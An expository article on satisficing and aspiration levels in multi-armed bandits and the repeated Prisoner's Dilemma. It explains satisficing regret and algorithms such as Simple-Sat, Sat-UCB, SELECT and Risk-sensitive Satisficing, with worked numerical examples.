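# Satisficing bandits and aspiration-based learning in repeated games

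## What aspirations, bandits and repeated games are

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets an aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. The aspiration level, written A, is the lowest payoff at which a decision-maker counts an outcome or action as good enough. When a satisficing learner faces the same choice repeatedly, it keeps choosing an action that yields at least A and looks for another when the payoff falls below A.

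The mathematical theories of bandit problems and repeated games both describe such learners. In a bandit problem, a single learner picks repeatedly among options of unknown quality. In a repeated game, each player's payoff also depends on what another player does, and that player may be learning too.

### Simon's account of satisficing

Herbert Simon brought the idea into economics in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He objected to standard economic theory's assumption that a decision-maker attaches a payoff to every possible outcome, ranks all the payoffs, and either knows what each action will lead to or can put probabilities on it. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity, and proposed a simpler procedure. The decision-maker sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the alternatives one after another, and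 takes the first satisfactory one. The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the aspiration level, a term that Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace to the psychologists Tamara Dembo and Kurt Lewin in the 1930s. Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a 1956 sequel, where he argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize.

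Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller only needs a lowest acceptable price. This rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though $25,000 is better. Simon's answer to this objection was that the seller may never face the two offers together.

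An appendix to the 1955 paper derives the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. Each day's acceptance price should equal the expected sale price if the seller refuses that day and sets later prices optimally. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $21,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The expected price on the last day is $16,000, so on the day before it the seller should refuse $15,000 and take $21,000. One day earlier, the expected price from waiting is a third of $21,000 plus two thirds of $16,000, so the acceptance price is about $17,667. An aspiration level chosen this way is optimal, but it requires the probability distribution of offers on every remaining day, which Simon doubted people have. Simon's realistic seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the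 price until one of them is acceptable.

Most of the later theory builds on that adjustment. Simon suggested that, in a sequence of choices, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle", but falling aspirations guarantee that something eventually counts as satisfactory, and rising ones leave few satisfactory options. Simon also noticed that a disappointed searcher can instead keep the same aspiration level and consider more alternatives. Searchers differ in how much they rely on each response, and Simon called those who keep looking more persistent.

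Two decades later, Simon went further in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). He suggested that in the long run, choice with adapting aspirations might even be equivalent to optimal choice, once the costs of search are counted. He offered no proof, and thought it mattered more that satisficing lets people choose with modest calculation and very incomplete information. The conjecture is still precise enough to test in a model where the optimal choice is known.

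Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing usually does worse than optimization when the alternatives and their probabilities are known, and can do very well when nobody can determine the best action. Bandits and repeated games fall somewhere between these two cases. The learner lacks the probabilities or the payoffs, but the theorist who wrote the model knows them and can calculate how far the learner ends up from the optimum.

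### Bandits and regret

A slot machine is a "one-armed bandit" in American slang, and a multi-armed bandit is the problem of a gambler choosing among several of them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) defines the basic version. There are K arms, and each arm i has its own probability distribution of rewards, with a mean reward μᵢ that the learner does not know. In every round the learner picks one arm and receives a random reward from its distribution, but never sees what the other arms would have paid. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the arms are treatments and each round is a patient.

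The running example is a bandit with three arms. They give a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively, and 0 otherwise, so these probabilities are also the mean rewards.

The learner must use rounds to find out which arm is best. Exploration means trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation means using the arm that looks best so far. A learner that only exploits can permanently abandon the best arm. Suppose it tries each arm of the example bandit once and then always picks the arm with the highest average so far. With probability 0.2 the best arm yields 0 on its single trial, and with probability 0.72 at least one of the other two yields 1. Both happen in about one run in seven. The best arm then has an average of zero, while some other arm has an average that will always stay above zero, so the learner never picks the best arm again. *Foundations of Reinforcement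 Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the failure of this greedy rule to motivate deliberate exploration.

The usual measure of the damage is standard regret, the total reward lost, in expectation, by not always choosing the arm with the highest mean. If μ* is the highest mean and Nᵢ(n) is the number of times the learner has picked arm i in n rounds, then

standard regret after n rounds = Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) · E[Nᵢ(n)].

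Each pull of an inferior arm increases standard regret by the gap between that arm's mean and the best arm's mean. In the example bandit, a pull of the middle arm adds 0.2 and a pull of the worst arm adds 0.5. A learner that pulls the best arm 700 times, the middle arm 200 times and the worst arm 100 times over 1,000 rounds has a standard regret of 40 + 50 = 90. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity pseudo-regret and show that good algorithms can keep its growth logarithmic in n, so the loss per round shrinks toward zero.

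Standard regret penalizes choosing the middle arm even when someone needs an average of only 0.5 and the arm gives 0.6. Researchers who study satisficing bandits therefore use satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls below A.

Random rewards also make "good enough" ambiguous, a problem Simon's seller does not face, because an arm's mean and its latest payoff can fall on opposite sides of A. With A = 0.5, the middle arm is good enough on average but pays 0 in four pulls out of ten, while the worst arm is not good enough on average but pays 1 in three pulls out of ten. A learner that compares A with its latest payoff therefore behaves quite differently from one that compares A with an estimate of the arm's mean. Work on bandits mostly uses means. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024), for example, defines a satisficing arm as one whose mean reward exceeds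 the threshold. Many models of learning in games use the latest payoff instead.

### Repeated games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the example bandit, the arms' payoff distributions do not depend on who pulls them or how often. Decision theorists call this a choice against nature, meaning that the environment may be random but does not react strategically. A game replaces nature with another player. Each player chooses an action, and the pair of actions determines what each receives. When the same two players play the same single-round game many times, the whole sequence is a repeated game and the single round is its stage game.

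Researchers have studied the Prisoner's Dilemma more than any other stage game. Each player can cooperate or defect. A player receives T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. The example dilemma sets T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) used these values to study aspiration-based learners. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the row player's payoff.

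| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Defecting gives 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore always the best reply, meaning the action with the highest payoff given the other player's action. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which both players are making best replies, so neither can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this stage game, and it gives each player 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3.

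An outcome is jointly efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change could benefit one player without hurting another. Mutual defection is not efficient, since both players would gain by moving to mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is efficient, but so are the two lopsided outcomes, because any move away from them would lower the lone defector's payoff. Joint efficiency alone therefore does not single out mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation does have the highest total payoff, 6 against 4 for a lopsided outcome and 2 for mutual defection, and taking turns at exploiting each other would bring each player an average of only 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition that, in a symmetric dilemma, mutual cooperation is efficient even against randomized play when R is at least half of T + S. That condition holds here, since R is 3 and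 half of T + S is 2.

Repetition changes which strategies are sensible. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, the players did not defect in every round. John Nash commented that a game with no known last round has other equilibria, and described one in which each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. This strategy is now called GRIM. Against a GRIM player in the example dilemma, cooperating earns 3 in every round, while defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, the expected total from cooperating is at least as high whenever δ is 1/3 or more.

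GRIM assumes a player who knows the game and thinks ahead. Most learners in aspiration theory do neither. In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, players use only their own past choices and payoffs. To such a player, a repeated game looks like a two-armed bandit whose arms are "cooperate" and "defect".

### Three meanings of "optimal"

The resemblance to a bandit misleads, because the word "optimal" splits into three meanings once another player is present.

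Against nature, the optimal choice is the best arm, which in the example bandit is the one that pays 0.8. The same standard applies to a game if the other player is a machine that cooperates with a fixed probability q whatever happens. Cooperating then earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 3q, so defection is the better arm.

The nearest equivalent against a player who might respond is a best reply to what that player is doing now. In the example dilemma, the best reply is again to defect in every round. But two players who both learn to make best replies end up with a payoff of 1 each, and neither has made a mistake by this standard.

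The best joint outcome is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. Neither player can achieve it alone, and each could earn more in any given round by defecting. A learner that reaches this outcome is not making a best reply, but it earns three times as much as each player earns when both make best replies.

Standard regret does not settle which meaning to use. If a player has cooperated with a GRIM player for 100 rounds, it has earned 300. Constant defection would have earned 400 against the GRIM player's recorded moves, which were all cooperative, and this suggests a regret of 100. But a player who had defected from the start would have earned 4 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, 103 in all. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of regret ambiguous because, against an opponent who reacts, the recorded payoffs are not the ones a different course of action would have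 produced. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also treats the standard definition as inadequate once the opponent adapts.

### Fixed and updated aspirations

An aspiration level is a number defined without reference to any of these optima, and its effect depends on its value. In the example bandit, only the best arm is good enough on average if the threshold is above 0.6 and no higher than 0.8. At 0.5 the middle arm is also good enough, and at 0.9 no arm is. In the example dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players when A = 2. When A = 1, mutual defection satisfies them too. When A = 3.5, no outcome satisfies both, because only a lone defector gets that much.

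If the aspiration A is fixed, much of the result therefore depends on its value, which someone has to choose well without knowing the arms or the game. An updated aspiration changes with experience, as Simon proposed. In the simplest version, called habituation, it drifts toward the payoffs the learner has recently received. Drift could correct a badly chosen initial aspiration. It could also do harm, because players stuck in mutual defection may come to expect a payoff of 1 and be content with it, while a player used to 4 may be disappointed with 3.

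Simon's conjecture can now be restated as two questions that have definite answers in specific models. Does an updated aspiration stop at a level that is good enough, or does it move toward an optimum? If it moves toward an optimum, is that optimum the best arm, a best reply or the best joint outcome?

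## Bandits with a fixed threshold

When the aspiration level A is fixed, a bandit learner only has to find an arm whose mean reward is at least A and keep pulling it. If A is realizable, meaning that at least one arm's mean exceeds it, some algorithms keep their total expected shortfall below a constant, however many rounds they play. No algorithm that works well on every bandit can keep standard regret below a constant in this way.

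### Satisficing regret and the two gaps

With Nᵢ(n) again standing for the number of pulls of arm i in n rounds,

satisficing regret after n rounds = Σᵢ max(A − μᵢ, 0) · E[Nᵢ(n)].

Arms with means at or above A add nothing to the satisficing regret. In the earlier example, the learner pulled the three arms 700, 200 and 100 times and had a standard regret of 90. If A = 0.5, only the worst arm is below A, and the satisficing regret is 100 × 0.2 = 20. If A = 0.7, the middle arm is also below A, and the satisficing regret is 200 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4 = 60.

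This learner's pulls have an average mean of 0.71, above 0.7, but its satisficing regret is still 60 because good pulls do not offset bad ones. Feng and colleagues chose this definition because they want every pull to be good enough. In one of their examples, a cloud operator has to answer at least 99% of requests within a time limit. A configuration that falls short gives users poor service, and better service at other times does not help those users. The distinction matters even more when the learner has limited resources. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, point out that such a learner can collect nearly the highest possible total reward while repeatedly missing the threshold, since high rewards in some rounds make up for low ones in others.

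Satisficing regret also differs from the measures used for thresholding bandits. There the learner has to identify all the arms above a threshold, and is scored on the accuracy of its final list or the number of pulls it needed. A satisficing learner needs only one such arm, but every pull of an arm below the threshold adds to its regret.

Two distances largely determine how hard the problem is. The satisficing gap is the distance from A down to the best arm below it, and the exceeding gap is the distance from A up to the best arm overall. In the example bandit with A = 0.5, the satisficing gap is 0.2 and the exceeding gap is 0.3. With A = 0.7, both are 0.1.

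### Simple-Sat

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, proved a constant bound for a very short algorithm, which they call Simple-Sat:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. In each later round, compute every arm's average reward so far.
3. If at least one average is A or more, pull the arm with the highest average.
4. If all the averages are below A, pull an arm at random, with equal probabilities.

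Without the random pulls in step 4, this would be the greedy rule, which can keep pulling the worst arm forever and never return to the best one. Simple-Sat with A = 0.5 avoids this because the worst arm's average approaches 0.3 as it is pulled. Once no arm has an average of at least 0.5, the random pulls can select the best arm again.

The proof works by counting the ways the algorithm can pull a failing arm. A failing arm i has shortfall dᵢ = A − μᵢ, and the exceeding gap is e = μ* − A.

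- The algorithm pulls arm i once at the start.
- It may pull arm i because good luck has lifted the arm's average to A or above. After m pulls, the probability of an overestimate that large is at most exp(−m·dᵢ²/2). These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all m is at most 2/dᵢ².
- It may pull arm i at random, which happens only while every average is below A, including the best arm's. A random pull is as likely to land on the best arm as on arm i, so in expectation both get the same number of random pulls. The best arm's average is below A after at most 2/e² of its pulls in expectation, so arm i gets at most that many random pulls too.

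Multiplying the expected number of pulls by dᵢ gives the bound:

satisficing regret ≤ Σ (dᵢ + 2/dᵢ + 2dᵢ/e²), summed over the failing arms.

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. In the example bandit with A = 0.5, the only failing arm has a shortfall of 0.2, and the bound is 0.2 + 10 + 4.4, or about 14.6. With A = 0.7, the middle arm contributes 0.1 + 20 + 20 and the worst arm 0.4 + 5 + 80, for a total of 125.5. The terms containing e account for 100 of that total. Most of the bound therefore comes from the possibility that the best arm's average falls below 0.7, which can easily happen when its mean is only 0.8.

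These upper limits are loose because the proof allows for noise as spread out as a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and rewards of 0 or 1 vary less. With Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper for such rewards, the same argument gives limits of about 3.8 for A = 0.5 and 31.8 for A = 0.7.

### Why standard regret keeps growing

T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that performs well on every bandit must pull each inferior arm at least about (log n)/D times. Here log is the natural logarithm, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm's reward distribution and the best arm's, which measures how easily the two can be told apart. In the example bandit this requires about 9.6 log n pulls of the middle arm and 1.7 log n pulls of the worst arm. Standard regret must therefore grow like 2.8 log n, so in the long run each tenfold increase in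 the number of rounds adds about 6.4.

The logarithm arises because the learner can never be certain which arm is best. If its middle arm has averaged 0.6, the arm's true mean could still be 0.9 and the pulls so far unlucky. A learner that stops checking risks losing a fixed amount every round, so it has to keep checking, though more and more rarely. With A = 0.5, this uncertainty does no harm, because a learner pulling an arm that meets the threshold cannot reduce its satisficing regret by finding a better one. It only needs to know whether its current arm is good enough, and every pull of that arm provides evidence of this.

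Standard algorithms keep testing other arms even after finding one that meets the threshold A. UCB1, for example, pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the arm's average reward plus a margin that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls and grows slowly with time. Michel and colleagues note that UCB1, like any other good standard algorithm, must pull the arms below A a logarithmic number of times, so its satisficing regret grows without limit.

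At A = 0.7 the contrast between the two kinds of regret seems to disappear. Only the best arm is good enough, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that satisficing is equivalent to optimizing when the threshold lies between the best and second-best arms. The proof for Simple-Sat limits the expected pulls of the middle arm to 401 and those of the worst arm to 213.5, so its standard regret stays below 401 × 0.2 + 213.5 × 0.5, or about 187, however long it runs. This does not contradict Lai and Robbins, because Simple-Sat with A = 0.7 does not perform well on every bandit. If the means were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, it could settle on the 0.8 arm. In the example bandit, 0.7 separates the best arm from the rest, so a learner given this threshold has information that Lai and Robbins's learner lacks. Simple-Sat adapts a 2013 algorithm by Sébastien Bubeck, Vianney Perchet and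 Philippe Rigollet for learners that know the best mean and a lower limit on its lead over the other arms.

Lenient regret, which Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor introduced in 2021, ignores losses smaller than a tolerance ε. One version measures shortfalls below μ* − ε. This is satisficing regret with A = μ* − ε, except that the learner knows ε and not A, which can weaken the guarantee. Merlis and Mannor's bounds are logarithmic in general and constant only when μ* is within ε of the highest possible reward. In the example bandit, μ* is 0.8 and the highest possible reward is 1. A tolerance of 0.3 corresponds to A = 0.5 and gives constant lenient regret, because 0.8 is within 0.3 of 1. A tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to A = 0.7 and gives only the logarithmic bound, although a learner that knows A = 0.7 can have constant regret.

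Knowing A does not help if the learner stops checking. A learner that explores for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the arm that looks best always has some chance of making a mistake. If the chance of committing to the worst arm is 1% and A = 0.5, each later round adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to expected satisficing regret, which comes to 2,000 over a million rounds. Longer exploration lowers the chance of a mistake, but its length has to grow with log n to keep the expected regret from mistakes bounded, and the exploration itself then adds logarithmic regret. Simple-Sat avoids this problem because it never commits. If it settles on a failing arm, further pulls bring the average down below A, and the search starts again.

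### A lower bound that did not hold

Before this result, a published claim held that logarithmic growth was unavoidable. *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2017) defines eight satisficing objectives by combining three binary choices. The learner can compare the threshold with an arm's mean reward or with the reward it has just received. The threshold can be so high that only the best arm meets it, or low enough to admit others. The learner can require certainty that its arm is good enough or accept a probability δ of being wrong.

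The choice between means and single rewards depends on the time scale. Reverdy and colleagues give the example of an animal that needs a minimum amount of food per day and finds it in many small portions, so that the mean portion matters. If each reward has to be adequate on its own, they count how often an arm's rewards reach the required level and put a threshold on that frequency. In the example bandit the two approaches are the same, because the frequency of 1s is the mean.

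Their version of satisficing regret counts a shortfall only in rounds when the learner is not confident enough that the chosen arm meets the threshold. They concluded that regret can stay bounded if δ is positive, but must grow logarithmically if the learner requires certainty (δ = 0), even when several arms are good enough. To prove the second claim, they used a theorem about bandits with multiple plays, where the learner pulls k arms each round and has to find the k best. They set k to the number of arms that meet the threshold.

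Michel and colleagues identified the mistake. The borrowed theorem is about a learner that pulls k arms at once and has to find all k good arms, whereas a satisficing learner can stop at one. For the example bandit with A = 0.5, the theorem would require about 5.4 log n pulls of the worst arm, enough to tell it apart from the middle arm. Simple-Sat pulls the worst arm at most 73 times in expectation, however long it runs. Reverdy and colleagues had published corrections in 2021 that did not mention the lower bound. Their model is Bayesian, so most of their results are not directly comparable with those of Michel and colleagues. The comparison works here because, when the learner demands certainty, Reverdy and colleagues' measure is never larger than satisficing regret, so a constant bound on satisficing regret also applies to it.

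Bounded regret therefore does not require settling for less than certainty, contrary to what Reverdy and colleagues thought. Simple-Sat has bounded regret even though it never establishes with certainty that its arm is good enough.

### Sat-UCB

Simple-Sat relies on A being realizable. If no arm reaches A, all the averages eventually stay below it, and the algorithm pulls arms at random for ever. Michel and colleagues therefore proposed a second algorithm, Sat-UCB, which also starts by pulling every arm once and then applies the first of these rules that fits:

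1. If some arms have averages of at least A, pull any one of them.
2. If no average reaches A but some upper confidence bounds do, pull one of the arms with such a bound at random.
3. If no upper confidence bound reaches A, follow UCB1.

The second rule keeps the algorithm searching among arms that might still be good enough, and the third gives it a logarithmic bound on standard regret when A is too high. The tradeoff is a larger constant for realizable thresholds, 7dᵢ/e² instead of 2dᵢ/e². For the example bandit, the bound rises from 14.6 to about 25.8 when A = 0.5, and from 125.5 to 375.5 when A = 0.7.

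Michel and colleagues tested Sat-UCB on 20 arms with normally distributed rewards and means evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95. With A = 0.8, four arms were good enough. Averaged over 100 runs, the satisficing regret of Sat-UCB levelled off, while that of UCB1 and of Reverdy and colleagues' satisficing algorithm kept growing. A simplified version called Sat-UCB+, which skips the random pulls and goes straight to UCB1 when no average reaches A, did best. Nobody has proved a constant regret bound for Sat-UCB+. An earlier draft of the paper contained a proof for essentially this version, but a reviewer found an error in it.

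### SELECT

Both algorithms have difficulty when there are very many arms. Suppose the arms are prices and mean profit changes smoothly with price. Some prices then have mean profits just below A. As Feng and colleagues explain, an arm with a small shortfall d needs on the order of 1/d² pulls before its average reliably shows that it falls below A, and these pulls add up to a total shortfall of about 1/d. With a continuous range of prices, d can be arbitrarily small, so the satisficing gap is zero and the bounds of Michel and colleagues become infinite.

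Feng and colleagues' algorithm, SELECT, replaces random search with an existing bandit algorithm and tests its suggestions strictly. It works in stages of increasing length. With finitely many arms, stage i goes as follows:

1. Run a standard bandit algorithm, such as UCB1, for 4ⁱ rounds. Choose one of these rounds at random, and take the arm pulled in it as the candidate.
2. Pull the candidate another 4ⁱ times.
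3. Keep pulling the candidate as long as its lower confidence bound is at least A. When the bound falls below A, start stage i + 1.

The lower confidence bound is the candidate's average since the start of step 2 minus a margin of √(4 log m / m), where m is the number of pulls in that average.

The random choice in step 1 works because a standard algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the regret over t rounds is R, an arm chosen at random from the algorithm's history is on average R/t worse than the best arm. This ratio shrinks from stage to stage, and once it is well below the exceeding gap, most candidates are good enough.

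Step 3 is strict because a candidate has to beat A by a clear margin. A failing arm that enters step 3 survives only about one more pull on average, even if its mean is just below A. The test would also eliminate good arms that have had few pulls, since their margins are wide, so step 2 forces pulls to narrow the margin before the test begins.

Total satisficing regret stays finite because late stages are rare. The bound on regret in a stage roughly doubles from one stage to the next as the stages get longer, but once the margins are small compared with the exceeding gap, each stage ends with a probability of at most one quarter. The expected regret from each further stage is therefore about half that from the one before.

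For K arms, Feng and colleagues obtain a bound of order K/e, up to logarithmic factors, where e is the exceeding gap. The bound no longer depends on the satisficing gap, and e is no longer squared. The method also covers continuous sets of arms. If the mean reward is a concave function of the arm, such as a profit curve with a single peak, the bound is again of order 1/e. If the arms are points in a d-dimensional cube and the only assumption is that the mean reward does not change too abruptly, the bound is of order 1/e^(d+1), so each extra dimension makes the bound much larger when the threshold is close to the optimum.

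The paper on budgets extends SELECT to learners with limited resources. Each candidate is a random mixture of arms, because there may be no single arm that is good enough and stays within the budget. The algorithm drops a candidate if its reward might fall below the threshold or its average consumption might exceed the budget per round.

### Lower bounds and which gap matters

Michel and colleagues adapted a result of Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet to show that every algorithm has satisficing regret of at least c·Σ 1/dᵢ on some bandit, where c is a constant and the sum runs over the failing arms. The term 2/dᵢ in their bounds therefore cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, but they left open whether the term containing e² is necessary. Feng and colleagues proved a lower bound of order K/e, which SELECT matches up to logarithmic factors.

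The two lower bounds use different hard cases. The 1/dᵢ bound uses bandits whose threshold equals the best mean, so the exceeding gap is zero and the difficulty is in detecting the arms below the threshold. Feng and colleagues put the threshold slightly below the best mean, which makes it hard to confirm that a good arm is good. SELECT-BoBW, a variant of SELECT for finitely many arms, also drops a candidate during step 2 if its upper confidence bound falls below A. Its regret is at most of order K divided by the larger of the two gaps, again up to logarithmic factors, so one wide gap is enough to make the problem easy. With A = 0.5 in the example bandit, the wider gap is the exceeding gap of 0.3. In *Understanding the Gaps in Satisficing Bandits*, Rouyer, Ortner and Auer (2024) examine the case where it is hard to tell whether any arm is good enough. Their lower bounds show that arms close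 to the threshold make learning harder even if the arms are easy to tell apart.

Feng and colleagues tested the variant on four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7, averaging over 5,000 runs. They compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far. The satisficing regret of Thompson sampling was still rising after 7,000 rounds, while that of SELECT-BoBW, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ barely rose after 2,500. SELECT-BoBW did best when it used Thompson sampling for its own search. Only the 0.8 arm exceeded the threshold, so the experiment measured how quickly the algorithms could find the best arm with the help of a well-placed threshold, but did not test how they choose between several satisfactory arms.

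An algorithm with constant expected regret can still, on rare occasions, have very large regret. Because the stages of SELECT quadruple in length, an unlucky late stage can be very long. Feng and colleagues show that on some two-armed bandits its satisficing regret is at least n/14 with probability at least ¼·exp(−2(log n)²), which shrinks more slowly than they consider safe. Their alternative, SELECT-LITE, lengthens its stages more gradually and uses wider margins. The probability that its regret exceeds x then falls roughly like exp(−x^ζ), where the user chooses ζ between 0 and 1. Its expected regret is still constant, though larger for higher ζ. Under standard regret, by contrast, any algorithm with similar protection against extreme losses has an expected regret that grows like a power of n.

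The constant bounds also assume that the arms never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) prove in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that logarithmic growth in regret generally returns when rewards can change at unknown times.

### Staying on the middle arm

With A = 0.5, a learner can pull the middle arm of the example bandit forever. Its satisficing regret then stops growing, while its standard regret rises by 0.2 each round.

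This can happen even under Simple-Sat, which always favours the arm with the highest average. Suppose the first pulls of the best and worst arms yield 0 and the first pull of the middle arm yields 1, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. Simple-Sat then keeps pulling the middle arm until its average falls below 0.5, and the probability that this never happens is 5/9. So Simple-Sat pulls the best arm only once in at least 4.7% of runs. Sat-UCB does the same in these runs, whichever arm its first rule favours, because only the middle arm's average reaches A.

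The preference matters when both the middle arm and the best arm have averages above A. Michel and colleagues tried three versions of Sat-UCB's first rule. The first pulls the arm with the highest average, as Simple-Sat does. The second applies UCB1 to the arms that meet the threshold, which also favours the arm with the highest average but occasionally rechecks the others. The third, which worked best in their experiments, chooses the arm with the largest share of its confidence interval above A. Arms whose whole interval lies above A tie for first, so a well-tested arm with a mean of 0.6 ranks as high as one with a mean of 0.8. The constant bound on satisficing regret holds for all three versions.

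SELECT is more likely to end up on the best arm because its candidates come from an algorithm that searches for the best arm, and because arms far above A pass its test more easily. In stage 5, the margin after the forced pulls is about 0.165, so the lower confidence bound is typically around 0.635 for the best arm, which passes, and around 0.435 for the middle arm, which fails. By stage 6, the margin has shrunk to 0.09, and the middle arm usually passes too. If SELECT reaches stage 6 and draws the middle arm, it can stay on it permanently.

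With a higher threshold, such as A = 0.7, the middle arm's average would eventually fall below A, and the learner would resume its search under any of these rules. Michel and colleagues leave open how much a learner could gain by moving A toward the best arm's mean as it learns.

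## Thresholds that are too high and rewards that change

Constant satisficing regret depends on two conditions: at least one arm has a mean above A, and the arms do not change. If A is above every mean, satisficing regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the learner does. The shortfall of arm i, A − μᵢ, is then the sum of A − μ* and μ* − μᵢ, so

satisficing regret after n rounds = n(A − μ*) + standard regret after n rounds.

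With A = 0.9 in the example bandit, the first term adds 0.1 per round. The learner that pulled the three arms 700, 200 and 100 times has a satisficing regret of 100 + 90 = 190, and better choices could have reduced only the 90. A learner with an unrealizable threshold therefore has the ordinary problem of finding the best arm.

### Falling back on optimization

When the threshold is too high, Simple-Sat keeps pulling arms at random forever, which adds about 0.23 per round to its standard regret in the example bandit. Sat-UCB does much better because it falls back on UCB1. Michel and colleagues prove that its standard regret then grows in the long run no faster than log n times the sum of 2/(μ* − μᵢ) over the inferior arms. In the example bandit, this bound is 14 log n, compared with Lai and Robbins's minimum of 2.8 log n.

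SELECT uses the same procedure when the threshold is unrealizable. Its candidates keep failing the test, so it moves from stage to stage. On average, each candidate performs as well as the run of the standard algorithm that supplied it. SELECT pulls the candidate for about as many rounds as that run lasted, so each stage loses about twice as much as the run alone. Feng and colleagues prove that SELECT keeps the standard algorithm's regret bound, up to logarithmic factors. In their pricing simulations, based on avocado sales data, it outperformed the other algorithms whether or not the threshold was attainable.

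### Risk-sensitive Satisficing

Sat-UCB ignores A when it chooses an arm by UCB1, and SELECT uses A only to test its candidates. In Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), a single formula governs every choice, and A is part of it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, define the value of an arm as

value of arm i = Nᵢ × (average reward of arm i − A),

where Nᵢ is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. The learner always pulls the arm with the highest value. Dividing all the values by the total number of pulls does not change their order, so RS can also be described as multiplying each arm's share of the trials by its average surplus over A.

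If several arms have averages above A, RS favours those with more pulls. With A = 0.5, a middle arm that has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls has a value of 10, while a best arm that has averaged 0.8 over 10 pulls has a value of 3. RS stays with the middle arm, whereas Simple-Sat would switch. If all the averages are below A, RS favours arms it has rarely tried, because multiplying by a larger number of pulls makes a negative value more negative. The name comes from a similar pattern in foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when they are short of food and reliable ones when they are not.

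The value is also a running total, of the same kind used in theories of case-based choice. Each pull adds the reward minus A, so an arm's value changes by μᵢ − A per pull on average. If a learner keeps pulling an arm with a mean below A, that arm's value falls until another arm's value is higher. An arm with a mean above A gains value on average and can stay ahead permanently. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi use this to prove that, if some arm's mean exceeds A and none equals it, an RS learner eventually pulls only arms that are good enough.

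Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also argue that standard regret stays finite when A lies midway between the best and second-best means. In the example bandit this means A = 0.7, and their formula gives a limit of about 15.7. The derivation treats the numbers of pulls as fixed and the rewards as normally distributed, and they acknowledge that the limit may be inaccurate. Regret stayed below it in their simulations. In another test, with 100 arms and A at the midpoint, RS found the best arm faster than a rule that works like Simple-Sat, which searches at random and so pulls terrible arms as often as promising ones. RS drops the worst arms soonest because their values fall fastest.

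### What RS does when A is out of reach

If A is above every mean, all the values fall. The learner pulls the arm with the highest value until that arm drops behind another, then pulls the new leader, and so on. The values therefore fall together. After many rounds Nᵢ(A − μᵢ) is roughly the same for every arm, which means that

long-run share of arm i is proportional to 1/(A − μᵢ).

With A = 1 in the example bandit, the shortfalls are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Their reciprocals are 5, 2.5 and about 1.43, which give the shares in the first row of this table.

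| A | Best arm | Middle arm | Worst arm | Standard regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 28% | 16% | 0.136 |
| 0.9 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 0.100 |
| 0.81 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 0.018 |

An RS learner with an unreachable aspiration A never settles, but it favours better arms, and does so more strongly the closer A is to the best mean. Setting A slightly too high loses little reward. At A = 0.81 the learner loses 0.018 per round, whereas at A = 0.59 it may settle on the middle arm and lose 0.2 per round indefinitely.

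*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, by Moto Shinriki, Yu Kono and Tatsuji Takahashi, gives another way to understand the endless search. Adding A to every value leaves the choice unchanged and turns RS into a comparison of estimates:

estimate for arm i = (1 − share of trials) × A + share of trials × average reward.

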